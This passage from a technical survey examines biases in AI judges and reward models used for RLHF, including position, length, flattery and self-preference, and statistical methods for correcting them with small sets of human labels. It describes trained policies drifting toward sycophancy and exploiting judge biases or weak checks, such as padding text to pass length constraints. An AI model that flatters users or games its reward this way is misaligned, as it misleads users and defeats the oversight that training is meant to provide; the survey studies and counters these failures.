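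Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, give an exact formula for this kind of shift. Let $p$ now be the share of the reference policy's answers with some property, and let $m_1$ and $m_0$ be the averages of $e^{r/\tau}$ over answers with and without it. The optimal policy changes the share by

$$\frac{p(1-p)\,(m_1 - m_0)}{p\,m_1 + (1-p)\,m_0}.$$

In the length example, this is the rise from 50% to 88%. If only 1% of the reference policy's answers had been long, the same bonus would have raised the share to about 7%. A small average bias can also mislead, because $m_1$ is an average of exponentials and a few answers with very high scores can dominate it when $\tau$ is small. A property can then spread even if the answers that have it score lower on average.

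### Position and length

Swapping the order of two answers reveals position bias without human labels. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) tried this on 1,120 answer pairs. The best of three small judges gave inconsistent verdicts on 25% of them, and the worst on 76%. *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) collected 9,312 judgements from four families of open models, and the winner changed in 55.4% of the swapped pairs. Noise alone cannot explain a rate that high, because if each call independently favoured one answer with probability $q$, the two verdicts would differ with probability $2q(1-q)$, which never exceeds one half.

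The direction of the bias varies with the judge and the layout of the prompt. In *BayesJudge* (2026), Claude Haiku 4.5 chose the second summary in both orders 794 times and the first once, while DeepSeek-V4-Flash had almost no consistent preference. In *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (Zarei, Chang and colleagues, 2026), four judges compared summaries of 200 *Guardian* science articles, and swapping the order reversed between 24% and 53% of forced choices. The judges usually favoured the summary next to the article, so moving the article from the top of the prompt to the bottom could reverse the bias. In a further test, the judges assessed each criterion separately. Letting them answer "equal" and adding a reflection step together cut order disagreement by 44–65%.

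Lee and colleagues dealt with position bias by averaging over both orders of the two answers. *Ordinal Credit Assignment* shows that the bias adds a term that depends only on the order of presentation, so randomizing the order also works over many pairs. Position bias becomes a problem if the order is correlated with something else, for example if the newest policy's answer always comes first.

Neither remedy works for length. In Zarei and colleagues' study, the longer summary won about 74% of decided comparisons, although winners were only 13–14 words longer on average. After the researchers made each model rewrite its summary until it was close to a fixed length, the longer one won 57%, with an average difference of about one word. Some of the original 74% may reflect real quality, since a longer summary can hold more facts, but the study had no human labels to separate quality from a preference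 for length.

Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, came closer to measuring the effect of single features. They had a language model rewrite an answer to add one feature, then rewrite the result to remove it. They compared the two rewrites with each other, rather than with the original, so that traces of the rewriting itself would not affect the comparison. They tested length, list structure, jargon, flattery and vagueness, and three people judged each of 100 pairs per feature. Reward models and AI judges disagreed with the human majority in 39.4% of cases.

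A strong preference for a feature was not always a bias. The models chose the version with lists 89.5% of the time, but people liked lists too, and the reward models disagreed with people on only about 15% of those pairs. AI judges chose the flattering version 75–85% of the time, while people chose it about half the time. If a reward model learned to prefer the flattering version 80% of the time between otherwise equal answers, it would give that version about 1.4 more reward, seven times the length bonus in the example above.

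These judges date from 2025, and newer ones may do better on flattery. But *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026) suggests that the problem is broader than a few features. It altered answers to test for 12 biases, including deference to cited authority and to an assertive tone, and found that even strong judges remained highly susceptible to several.

### Preference for the judge's own family

A judge that often picks its own model's answers may be biased, or the answers may be better. Awuni and colleagues show how easily the two are confused when bias is measured in the obvious way, by comparing a judge's support for its own model family with its support for other families. By this measure, the Qwen judge favoured its own family by 16 percentage points and the Yi judge did not favour its own at all, but Qwen's answers were also the strongest of the four families and Yi's the weakest.

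Their correction keeps the answers fixed and changes the judge. Write the support that judge $j$ gives to family $c$ as

$$P(j,c) = 0.5 + b_c + \gamma_{jc},$$

where $b_c$ is the general strength of the family's answers and $\gamma_{jc}$ is the extra support from this particular judge. With four families, the obvious measure estimates $\tfrac{4}{3}(b_c + \gamma_{cc})$. Comparing the Qwen judge's support for Qwen with the other judges' support for Qwen removes $b_c$ and leaves $\tfrac{4}{3}\gamma_{cc}$. The preference then came to 7.6 points for both Qwen and Yi, and it was positive for all four families, between 3.4 and 8.4 points.

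Familiar wording may explain much of the judges' preference for text from their own model family. Judges gave each token of that text about twice the probability they gave to tokens of other text, and controlling for this difference reduced the family effect by 61%. Familiarity is not the whole explanation, since *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) still found self-preference among the most predictable answers, at least for code.

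Results elsewhere are mixed:

- *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) found that every judge ranked its own medical answers higher than outside judges did. Hiding the models' names removed only about 8% of the bias.
- *Play Favorites* (2025) controlled for quality and found a positive bias in GPT models and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but a negative one in Llama 3 8B.
- *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (2026) subtracted both human scores and the average of the other judges, and found no family preference.
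- Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, had judges score selections instead of generated text. Self-preference disappeared when the source was hidden, but labelling a selection as the judge's own raised its score, whoever had made it.

The last result fits the familiarity explanation, because a selection contains little writing style for a judge to recognise. Self-preference seems common but far from universal, and a developer cannot assume how strong it will be in a new judge, or even whether that judge will favour its own outputs or rate them lower.

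It may also matter less for RLAIF than for leaderboards. When both answers in a comparison come from the same policy, a fixed bonus for that policy's text cancels out, though it does not when developers build preference pairs from several models' answers. A preference for familiar text does not cancel even within one policy, because some of the policy's answers resemble the judge's writing more than others, and training can move the policy towards those answers.

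### Preference leakage

A judge can also overrate a policy because the judge is related to the model that generated the policy's training data. Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) call this bias preference leakage in their paper *Preference Leakage*. The judge and the generator may be the same model, one may be derived from the other, or they may belong to the same family. The policy picks up the generator's style, and the judge rewards that style.

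Li and colleagues had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each answer the same 30,000 prompts. They trained separate copies of two smaller base models on each set of answers, then had the three larger models judge these students against one another. The leakage score compares two judges at a time. It measures how far each judge's win rate for its own student exceeds the average of both judges' rates for that student, as a percentage of that average. If a student's win rate is 60% under the judge whose answers it was trained on and 40% under the other, the average is 50% and the excess is 10 points, or 20% of the average.

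The score for GPT-4o and Gemini was 24% with one base model and 28% with the other. For Llama and Gemini, it was 16% and 22%. It was close to zero for GPT-4o and Llama, but it would also be near zero if both judges overrated the same style, because it measures only differences between the two. Leakage grew with the share of synthetic data in the training mix and was greatest in the smallest student models. Li and colleagues suggest that small models mainly learn the surface features that recur in the data.

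### How closely judges and people agree

Han and Kim (2026), in *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking*, tested recent judges in a preregistered study of 4,000 "battles" from Chatbot Arena, where users vote between answers from two anonymous models. They measured agreement with Cohen's $\kappa$, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. The median over five judges was 0.22. For comparison, two trained annotators in the study by Awuni and colleagues reached 0.48, agreeing on 66.5% of 400 pairs.

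The gap between these numbers overstates the judges' weakness. The two studies used different data, and Han and Kim recorded a tie whenever a judge changed its verdict after the order of the two responses was swapped. They had excluded battles in which the user voted for a tie, so each tie recorded for a judge counted as a disagreement with the user.

A single person's label is also a noisy standard. Suppose each person matches the majority view with probability $h$, independently of the others. Two people then agree with probability $h^2 + (1-h)^2$. The 72.6% agreement among InstructGPT's labellers would imply an $h$ of about 84%, so a judge that always matched the majority would agree with a single label about 84% of the time. A judge that agrees with people as often as they agree with each other is therefore about as accurate as one person, and could still improve. Its errors may still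 do more harm in training than a person's, because a bias doesn't average out as people's independent mistakes do.

Han and Kim could check this by pooling votes. Voters had a clear favourite in 23 of the 33 pairs formed from nine models. The researchers asked how many verdicts each judge needed to reproduce the voters' choice reliably.

| Judge | $\kappa$ with votes | Rank correlation with voters | Consistent across orders | Preference for own provider | Pairs not settled by up to 100 verdicts (of 23) |
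|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 0.30 | 0.89 | 86% | +19 points | 1 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.27 | 0.89 | 83% | −14 points | 1 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0.22 | 0.67 | 88% | +13 points | 6 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.20 | 0.67 | 89% | +17 points | 8 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 0.05 | 0.17 | 79% | −4 points (not significant) | 16 |

Flash-Lite and Haiku settled 22 of the 23 pairs with 25 verdicts each, while human votes needed 50 or more on eight pairs. Luna failed on 16 pairs. The two small judges had less variance than individual voters, but more verdicts from Luna would mostly have repeated its bias. Luna ran with its reasoning turned off, so its result may reflect that setting more than the model. Opus was the most consistent across orders but only fourth in agreement with voters, so a consistent judge does not necessarily agree with people.

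Checking an AI judge against a second AI judge is a poor substitute for checking it against people. Flash-Lite and Haiku agreed on all 23 pairs, including the one they both got wrong. Han and Kim cite an analysis by Chatbot Arena's team, which found that when twelve judges all chose the same answer, the voter agreed only 60.6% of the time. Either the judges share a bias or the voters are noisy, and with only one vote per battle, we can't tell which.

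### Human labels are biased too

A defender of AI judges could argue that people are the wrong standard. Opus and Sonnet may have disagreed with Arena's voters because the models give more weight to correctness and less to presentation. Han and Kim raise this possibility but do not test it.

There is good evidence that preference data contain biases that developers would not want to copy. When only one answer contained a list, labellers in the training data that Bharadwaj and colleagues examined chose it 65.5% of the time. To study sycophancy, meaning agreement with a user's false belief, Shapira and colleagues took prompts containing such beliefs, generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting answers for each, and scored them with public reward models. On 30–40% of the prompts, the agreeing answers scored higher on average.

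They then sampled several answers to each prompt from an ordinary model and kept the one with the highest score. Sycophancy rose with the number of samples on prompts where agreement had scored higher, and fell on the others. The experiment tests reward models, not the raters behind them, so the claim that human bias is the source rests on the paper's theory and on earlier studies of raters.

Shapira and colleagues see this as an argument for feedback that does not come from people. But AI judges favoured flattery more than people did, which is evidence against that argument. Replacing human labellers changes the biases, and each change has to be checked to see whether it is an improvement. The answer also depends on what the judge is meant to measure. Votes from ordinary users are a reasonable standard for what users like, but a judge of factual accuracy needs testing against experts or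 known answers.

### What agreement predicts about the trained policy

*RewardBench 2* (2025) found that accuracy on its benchmark was a good predictor of performance in best-of-N sampling, where a reward model picks the best of several answers from a fixed policy. In reinforcement learning, high accuracy was necessary but not sufficient for good performance. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) likewise cites several experiments in which more accurate reward models did not produce better policies.

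*R-Align* (2026) compared two judges with similar accuracy on standard benchmarks, Qwen3-14B and RRM-32B, by using each to train the same 8-billion-parameter policy. The measured reward rose steadily in both runs. The policy trained with Qwen3-14B kept improving on general, science, coding and instruction-following tests, but the average score of the one trained with RRM-32B collapsed.

For example, suppose a judge's only mistake is to give answers with a certain flaw a reward 1 higher than sound answers, and 1% of the reference policy's answers have that flaw. Only about 2% of random pairs contain exactly one flawed answer, so the judge can be 98% accurate. If the sound answers have roughly equal rewards, the optimal policy gives flawed answers less than 3% of the time at $\tau = 1$ but more than 99% of the time at $\tau = 0.1$. A judge with 25% random errors would score much lower on the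 benchmark but do much less damage. Lee and colleagues' small judge, which agreed with people on only 62.7% of pairs but trained a nearly equal policy, may have been closer to this kind.

Accuracy also doesn't depend on the size of the reward gaps. Dividing every reward by ten leaves accuracy unchanged but has the same effect on the optimal policy as multiplying $\tau$ by ten. Benchmark agreement helps reject bad judges but is weak evidence for choosing between two good ones.

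### Auditing a judge

A useful audit therefore has to look for patterns in the errors, on the kinds of answers that training will produce. The studies above suggest a procedure:

1. **Label a sample from the current policy.** Draw a few hundred training prompts, sample two answers to each, and have at least two people compare them without seeing the judge's verdict. The second label shows how often people agree with each other. With 400 pairs, the margin of error on the judge's agreement rate is about 5 points.
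2. **Swap the order.** Run the judge on every pair both ways round, and repeat some calls unchanged. The repeats show how much of the inconsistency is ordinary noise. Han and Kim's judges gave the same result three times running on 81–100% of repeated battles.
3. **Test matched pairs.** Change one feature at a time, as Bharadwaj and colleagues did, and show the pairs to people as well, because their own preference may not be 50%. Detecting a 55% preference reliably takes about 800 pairs if the judge returns only a verdict. Its probabilities, where available, can reveal the same bias with fewer.
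4. **Break the errors down by subgroup.** Compare error rates by topic, language, answer length and source model. Small groups need extra labels, since 40 pairs leave a margin of about 15 points.
5. **Repeat as the policy changes.** A length bias measured on answers 50 words apart may not hold when training has produced answers 500 words apart.

A regression can put the results of steps 1 to 4 on one scale. AISI, the UK government's AI Security Institute, models scores as a function of who graded the answer and of the answer's properties, with uncertainty estimates for each effect. For pairwise labels, a simple version is

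$$\log\frac{P(\text{judge picks } y_1)}{P(\text{judge picks } y_2)} = a\,h + b\,(f_1 - f_2) + c\,s,$$

where $h$ is the log-odds that people prefer $y_1$, $f_1$ and $f_2$ are the two answers' values of some feature, and $s$ is $+1$ if $y_1$ comes first and $-1$ if it comes second. The coefficient $b$ is the judge's bonus per unit of the feature, and $e^{b/\tau}$ estimates how strongly training will multiply the odds of an answer with one unit more. That number is more informative than an agreement rate, because it includes the strength of optimisation. It is only as good as the estimate of $h$, though. With two or three labels per pair, $h$ is noisy, and some real differences in quality can show up as bias.

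*Judge Reliability Harness* (Dev, Sloan and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool from the research organisation RAND that automates part of the work by running repeatable reliability tests on a judge. But matched pairs can only test the features that someone thought to include, and a policy in training may exploit others. Labelling extra answers from among the judge's highest-scoring ones helps catch this, because that is where overrated answers collect.

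Adding the audit's human labels to the training set will barely reduce a bias that the audit finds. For example, mixing 400 human labels into 100,000 AI labels that slightly favor longer answers leaves more than 99% of that bias in the pooled data. Xia, Xia and colleagues (2026) make the same point in *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback*. They instead use a few human labels to estimate the judge's error and subtract it.

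## Correcting a biased judge with a small set of human labels

One way to correct a judge is to estimate a known bias, such as extra credit for length, and subtract it. This helps only if the feature behind the bias is unrelated to quality. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026) tested the approach on picking the best few of several answers. Removing the effect of length helped on a benchmark where length was irrelevant, but hurt on machine-written summaries, where length correlated at 0.79 with people's quality scores. It also hurt slightly on a set of answers ranked by GPT-4, where the share of the top two answers recovered fell from 58% to 52%.

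If people and the judge label the same pairs, the average difference between their labels measures the judge's net error, even if the cause of the bias is unknown. This measurement is noisy because there are few human labels.

### Prediction-powered inference

Suppose a developer wants to know how often people prefer a new policy's answers to an old one's. Prediction-powered inference combines many AI labels with a few human ones in three steps:

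1. The judge labels a large set of $N$ pairs, and the developer averages its labels.
2. People label a small set of $n$ pairs, and the judge labels the same pairs.
3. The developer adds the average human-minus-judge difference on the small set to the judge's average on the large set.

Let $z$ be 1 if a person prefers the new policy's answer and 0 otherwise, and let $\hat z$ be the judge's label for the same pair. The estimate is

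$$\hat\theta = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \hat z_i + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\big(z_j - \hat z_j\big),$$

where the first sum runs over the large set and the second over the small one. If both sets are random samples of the same kind of pairs, the judge's average error is the same in both and cancels. The estimate is then unbiased, however bad the judge is. Xia and colleagues trace this construction back to survey sampling in the 1970s.

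For example, an evaluation might have a small set of 500 pairs with human labels and a large set of 50,000 pairs with AI labels. People's true preference rate for the new policy is 50%. The judge's is 55%, and it agrees with the human label on 80% of pairs. In one possible run, people choose the new policy on 48% of the small set, while the judge chooses it on 54% of the small set and 55% of the large one. Adding the difference between people and the judge on the small set to the judge's rate on the large set gives a corrected estimate of $55 + (48 - 54) = 49\%$.

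The table below compares the methods over many such runs. Its last column gives the number of human labels that would produce the same typical error on their own.

| Method | Bias | Standard error | Worth in human labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 human labels alone | 0 | 2.2 points | 500 |
| 50,000 AI labels alone | 5 points | 0.2 points | 100 |
| Plain correction | 0 | 2.0 points | 625 |
| Optimally weighted correction | 0 | 1.8 points | 780 |

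The correction removes the judge's bias, but the 50,000 extra labels improve precision only modestly. Nearly all the remaining error comes from averaging the difference $z - \hat z$ over only 500 pairs. This difference is nonzero on 20% of pairs, so its variance is $0.20 - 0.05^2 = 0.1975$, not far below the human label's variance of 0.25.

If the judge agreed with people on less than about 75% of pairs, the difference between its label and the human label would vary more than the human label itself, and the plain correction would be worse than using the human labels alone. InstructGPT's labellers agreed with each other slightly less often than that, so even a second person used as the judge could fall below this threshold.

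Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic (2023), in *PPI++*, solve this problem by giving the judge's labels an adjustable weight $\lambda$:

$$\hat\theta_\lambda = \bar z_n + \lambda\big(\bar{\hat z}_N - \bar{\hat z}_n\big),$$

where the bars are averages and the subscripts show which set they cover. The bracket is zero on average, so the estimate is unbiased for any fixed $\lambda$. At $\lambda = 1$ it is the plain correction, and at $\lambda = 0$ it ignores the judge. The bracket measures how unusual the small sample is. In the run above, the judge's average was one point lower on the small set than on the large one, which suggests that the small set contained slightly too few pairs favouring the new policy. The best weight is

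$$\lambda^* = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(z, \hat z)}{(1 + n/N)\,\mathrm{Var}(\hat z)},$$

which is 0.6 in the example, so the estimate rises from 48% to 48.6%.

With enough data, the weighted version is essentially never worse than human labels alone. With few human labels, the estimate of $\lambda^*$ is noisy. *ABC-Align* (Frankel, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) cites a proof that in that case the method can do worse than human labels alone, unless the judge's labels correlate strongly enough with people's.

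*Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) instead builds the judge's true and false positive rates into the estimate and lets them differ between kinds of output. In the example, the judge picks the new policy on 85% of the pairs where people do and on 25% of the others. Since the judge picks it on 55% of pairs overall, people must prefer it on 50%. This method also needs human labels to measure those rates.

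### How many human labels a judge can save

Even with unlimited AI labels, the 500 human labels in the example would give an estimate only as precise as about 786 human labels would give alone. If $\rho$ is the correlation between human and judge labels, the best correction multiplies the effective number of human labels by at most $1/(1-\rho^2)$, and here $\rho^2$ is 0.36. *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2024) proves that no unbiased method can beat the optimally weighted correction if the human labels are a random sample and the method treats the judge as a black box.

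Their main theorem bounds $\rho$. Suppose a model answers correctly with probability $b$ and the judge's verdicts on its answers match the truth with probability $A$. If $0.5 \le A \le b$, then $\rho^2 \le 0.5$, so the judge can at most double the value of the human labels. The condition usually holds when a developer tests a new model that is better than any available judge, provided judging an answer is about as hard as producing it.

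Suppose a model gets 900 of 1,000 questions right and a judge agrees with the truth on 90% of its answers. In a good case, the judge flags all 100 wrong answers but also flags 100 correct ones. Half the flags are then false alarms, a share that only human labels can reveal. Using this judge makes each human label worth 1.8 times as much. A judge that accepted every answer would also agree with the truth 90% of the time, but its labels would add no information to the human ones.

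The theorem does not directly cover comparisons between two similar policies, because $b$ is then near 50% and any useful judge agrees with people more often than that. But the limit of $1/(1-\rho^2)$ still holds. If people and the judge each choose the new policy about half the time, then $\rho = 2A - 1$, and doubling the value of the human labels requires an agreement rate above 85%. This may be impossible when people disagree with each other. For example, agreement with a single InstructGPT labeller has a ceiling of about 84%, which limits the gain to a factor of about 1.8.

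Dorner and colleagues also calculated the best possible factor by which a judge could increase the effective sample size on real benchmarks. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, and MT-Bench, a set of chatbot comparisons, the factor stayed below two except when leading models judged the much weaker Llama 2 7B. On MMLU it was often far below two. In the earlier studies they review, the gain rarely exceeded 50%.

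The limit is higher if the judge makes fewer mistakes than the model, which may happen when judging is much easier than answering. A judge that makes half as many mistakes raises the limit from two to four. Using the judge's probabilities instead of its verdicts gave a somewhat higher factor, but not above two for models as strong as the judge. Sampling separately from different groups of questions also rarely helped by more than a factor of two at the frontier. The theorem applies only to unbiased estimators, so a method that accepts some bias can exceed the limit.

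A judge may therefore halve the number of human labels a frontier developer needs for an unbiased evaluation, but it won't cut that number from thousands to dozens.

### Correcting the training loss

Training needs more than one average preference, because the policy has to learn from each pair. Xia and colleagues apply the same correction to the DPO loss. Write $\Delta$ for the reward gap between the two answers that the policy implies, and $\ell(\Delta, z)$ for the ordinary loss, which is $-\log\sigma(\Delta)$ if the label favours the first answer and $-\log\sigma(-\Delta)$ if it favours the second. The debiased loss is

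$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \ell(\Delta_i, \hat z_i) \;-\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} w_j\,\big[\ell(\Delta_j, \hat z_j) - \ell(\Delta_j, z_j)\big].$$

The first part is ordinary DPO on AI labels. The second part estimates how much the judge's errors change the loss and subtracts that amount. Pairs on which people and the judge agree contribute nothing to this second part. If a person chose the first answer and the judge chose the second, the bracket simplifies to $\Delta$, so minimising the loss pushes the gap towards the person's choice.

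If a judge favours flattery but people are indifferent to it, DPO on the judge's labels would train the policy towards a reward gap in favour of flattery. The corrected loss, with enough human labels, is smallest when that gap is zero.

The correction also risks overfitting. Ordinary DPO pushes less on a pair as the policy learns its label, but the push from the bracket stays constant however large the reward gap becomes. A flexible policy could therefore keep lowering its loss by exaggerating the gaps on a few hundred human-labelled pairs. The theory assumes bounded rewards, which rules this out. Xia and colleagues trained for only one pass through the data, which probably helped.

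The weight $w_j$ allows the human-labelled pairs to come from a different source. It is the density ratio, meaning the probability of the pair under the model that wrote the AI-labelled answers divided by its probability under the source of the human-labelled ones:

$$w = \frac{\pi_{\mathrm{AI}}(y_1 \mid x)\,\pi_{\mathrm{AI}}(y_2 \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{Hum}}(y_1 \mid x)\,\pi_{\mathrm{Hum}}(y_2 \mid x)}.$$

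If each answer in a pair is twice as likely under the first model as under the second source, the pair counts four times. The second source is often an old dataset, and the probabilities of its answers are unknown. Xia and colleagues therefore trained a classifier to tell which source an answer came from and converted its output into the ratio of the two probabilities. They scored each pair with a classifier that had not been trained on it.

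Under the stronger assumptions, the part of the policy's error that comes from the small human set is at most of order $\sqrt{\nu/n}$, where $\nu$ is the rate at which the judge disagrees with people and $n$ is the number of human labels. Halving $\nu$ therefore lowers this bound as much as doubling $n$. A wrong density ratio adds further error, which also shrinks as the judge improves.

#### Results with deliberately biased judges

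Xia and colleagues built judges with known biases for three tasks. A sentiment judge chose the first of two film reviews whenever their scores were close, a summary judge chose the longer summary, and a dialogue judge chose answers to which it assigned a higher probability. The judges agreed with the target labels on 63.0%, 63.1% and 67.1% of pairs, respectively. The target labels covered 20% of the data.

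The target labels in these experiments came from models instead of people. Claude Haiku 5.5 labeled the summaries and dialogue, and another sentiment model labeled the film reviews. The experiments therefore test whether the method can recover one model's preferences from another's biased labels, but not how well it works when humans disagree.

The table gives win rates against the fine-tuned starting model for reviews, and against answers from the original datasets for summaries and dialogue. Training did not use GPT-6 Luna.

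| Task and evaluator | DPO on mixed labels | Debiased DPO | DPO on target labels throughout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews, sentiment model | 83.1% | 86.8% | 89.9% |
| Summaries, Claude Haiku 5.5 | 71.8% | 74.6% | 81.6% |
| Summaries, GPT-6 Luna | 71.9% | 74.1% | 77.2% |
| Dialogue, Claude Haiku 5.5 | 57.0% | 59.7% | 64.5% |
| Dialogue, GPT-6 Luna | 53.8% | 55.4% | 58.9% |

Debiasing closed between 29% and 55% of the gap to the policy trained on clean labels. The gains on dialogue could be due to chance, because each win rate there has a margin of error of about 2 points. The margins also don't include variation between training runs. The main comparisons lack a policy trained only on the 20% of target labels, which would show how much the biased labels contributed after correction.

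The density ratio made little difference. On summaries, setting every ratio to 1 lowered the win rate by 0.6 points under Haiku and 0.5 under Luna. Xia and colleagues had limited the ratios to between 0.8 and 1.25, so this result can't show what a full correction would do.

Their second method, debiased identity preference optimisation (DIPO), directly estimates the probability that people would prefer the current policy's answer to the reference policy's, without assuming the Bradley-Terry model. The judge compares fresh answers from both policies at each step, and reweighted human labels correct the result. On summaries, this raised the win rate from 65.6% to 69.8% under Haiku, but under Luna the rate fell from 67.7% to 67.0%.

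A version with an extra term based only on target labels reached 75.8% and 72.2%. Xia and colleagues point out that the extra term also halves the effective KL penalty, so some of the improvement may come from letting the policy move further from the reference policy.

### Accepting some bias to reduce noise

The limited precision of the 500-label example returns in training. At each step, the training program estimates a gradient, the direction in which to change the model's parameters, from a batch of $n$ human-labelled and $N$ AI-labelled pairs. An unbiased correction has to give the human-label gradient full weight, and AI labels can cancel only the part of its noise that they predict. Frankel and colleagues show that the variance of every such estimator is at least

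$$\frac{S}{n}, \qquad S = V(1-\rho^2),$$

where $V$ is the variance of the gradient from one human-labelled pair and $\rho$ measures its correlation with the gradient from the judge's label. Adding AI labels does not lower this floor. In the 500-label example, where the quantity to estimate is a simple average, $S$ is 0.159 and the floor is a standard error of 1.8 points. The weighted correction with 50,000 AI labels has practically reached it.

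ABC-Align gets below the floor by giving up unbiasedness. With plentiful AI labels, its gradient is in effect a weighted average of two estimates. The corrected gradient gets weight $a$, and the gradient from AI labels alone gets weight $1-a$. If $B$ is the size of the AI-label gradient's bias, the mean squared error is

$$(1-a)^2B^2 + a^2\,\frac{S}{n}.$$

The first term is the squared bias and the second the variance. The sum is smallest at

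$$a^* = \frac{B^2}{B^2 + S/n},$$

where it equals $a^*S/n$. For $S = 1$ and $n = 100$, the floor is 0.01. If $B^2$ is also 0.01, the best weight is one half. Squared bias and variance then contribute 0.0025 each, and their sum of 0.005 is half the floor. If $B^2$ is 1, the best weight is 0.99 and the method gains almost nothing. If $B^2$ is 0.0001, the best weight is about 0.01 and the error falls by 99%.

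In the 500-label example, the formula reduces the typical error only from 1.8 to 1.7 points, because a 5-point bias is large compared with the noise. With 50 human labels, it would reduce the error from 5.6 to 3.7 points. But using the formula requires knowing the size of the bias, and an estimate from 50 labels would have a standard error of 6.3 points. Accepting bias helps most when human labels are scarce, which is also when a developer knows least about its size.

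ABC-Align adjusts the weights throughout training. To avoid mistaking noise for bias, it splits each batch of human-labelled pairs in half and compares the human-minus-judge differences of the two halves. A real bias points the same way in both, while independent noise cancels on average.

Even when the error at each step is low, the final policy can be poor, because an accepted bias pushes the policy in a consistent direction, while noise from fresh batches partly averages out over thousands of steps. Frankel and colleagues acknowledge that their convergence guarantee contains this bias, and propose a variant that subtracts a running estimate of it.

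#### Results for reward models, DPO and GRPO

For the reward-model experiments, Frankel and colleagues trained only the final scoring layer of Llama 3.2 3B, a small open model from Meta. They kept the original labels for 1% to 10% of a public preference dataset and randomly flipped 5% to 20% of the rest. In the hardest case, with 1% clean labels and 20% of the rest flipped, ABC-Align reached 77% accuracy on held-out pairs, compared with 70% for an earlier unbiased method and 64% for training on the clean labels alone.

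Random flips are a mild test for a method meant to handle biased judges. A second experiment kept 5% of the original labels and used weaker reward models as judges, whose errors were concentrated on features such as length and formatting. The last four columns give accuracy on held-out pairs.

| Judge | Agreement with original labels | Original labels only | Pooled labels | Unbiased correction | ABC-Align |
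|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 82% | 66% | 71% | 72% | 76% |
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 74% | 66% | 68% | 71% | 78% |
| GPT-2 Large | 66% | 66% | 64% | 70% | 73% |
| Untrained scoring layer | 50% | 66% | 55% | 66% | 71% |

ABC-Align did best with every judge, but its five-point gain over the original labels alone in the last row is puzzling, because an untrained judge provides no information about the preferences. The gain probably comes from a side effect on optimisation, such as smaller or smoother steps, which may also explain some of the gain with the other judges. As expected, the pooled labels do more harm than good once the judge is poor.

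Frankel and colleagues used DPO to train all of Llama 3.2 3B's parameters on UltraFeedback, a public dataset of about 60,000 pairs originally labeled by GPT-4. They flipped 10% of the labels outside the trusted subset. With 5% trusted labels, ABC-Align reached 72% accuracy, against 69% for the unbiased correction and 64% for the trusted labels alone. Even with 30% trusted labels, training on those alone reached only 68%. Accuracy here is how often the policy's implied reward ranks held-out pairs correctly, which doesn't show whether people would prefer its answers.

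The GRPO experiment trained the same model on grade-school maths problems. An automatic check graded the answers to a small share of the prompts, and a noisy reward model graded the rest. ABC-Align solved 72.1% of held-out problems with checks on 5% of prompts and 75.2% with checks on 30%. The unbiased correction scored 1.5 to 2 points lower.

### When the policy moves away from the human labels

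All these corrections assume that the judge's error on the human-labelled pairs is informative about its error on the answers it is used to score. This assumption becomes less reliable during training because the policy's answers change.

In principle, the density ratio can correct for this by giving more weight to the human-labelled answers that resemble the trained policy's, but uneven weights make the estimate less precise. Suppose 1% of the reference policy's answers have some property and half of the trained policy's do. Among 500 human-labelled answers from the reference policy, only about five will have the property. Each of those five needs a weight of 50, while the others get a weight of about 0.5. The weighted average is then about as precise as an average of 20 equally weighted answers.

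Small differences between policies also multiply over a long answer. If the new policy gives each of 200 tokens a probability 5% higher than the old one did, the probability ratio for the whole answer is about 17,000.

Limiting the weights reduces the noise but brings back the bias. With Xia and colleagues' cap of 1.25 and floor of 0.8, the five answers in the example would make up less than 2% of the total weight instead of half. When they widened the range to 0.7–1.43, the win rates on summaries fell by about a point. This is consistent with larger weights doing more harm by adding noise than good by removing bias, but the drop is close to the margin of error.

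If the human set contains no answers with the property, no weighting can help. The theory excludes this case by assuming that any answer the policy might write had some chance of being included in the human set. A developer can't confirm this assumption from the old labels, because the missing answers aren't among them.

The practical remedy is to collect new human labels as the policy changes. At a dollar or more each, 500 new labels are affordable, but waiting for them interrupts training. Frankel and colleagues avoided this interruption in their GRPO experiment because their trusted labels came from a program, which could check the current policy's answers at every step.

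## Building an automatic check and training on it

A program can supply the reward only if developers can express what they want in a form the program can test, and if the policy produces enough passing answers to learn from.

### Four kinds of verifier

An answer matcher extracts the final result from an answer and compares it with a stored one. In the best-known training run of this kind, described in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the company DeepSeek told its model to put maths results in a fixed format, such as inside a box, so that the matcher could find them. If the stored result is right, any answer that passes also has the right result, but the steps that led to it may be wrong. On a multiple-choice question with four options, a blind guess passes a quarter of the time.

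Unit tests run a program on chosen inputs and compare its outputs with the expected ones. Passing them shows only that the program behaves correctly on those inputs.

Constraint checks cover instructions that a program can verify by counting or searching, such as a minimum number of words or a ban on commas. Tulu 3 took its constraints from a fixed list of templates and used a checking function for each. A text can pass such a check and still be useless, for example if it repeats one sentence to reach the minimum length.

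Proof checkers such as Lean verify that every step of a formal proof follows by the rules of logic. This is the strongest guarantee of the four, but it applies only to the formal statement, which someone has to translate from the original question. In Lean, subtraction on natural numbers stops at zero, so 2 − 3 equals 0. A translator who picks the wrong type of number can turn a hard question about differences into a trivial one.

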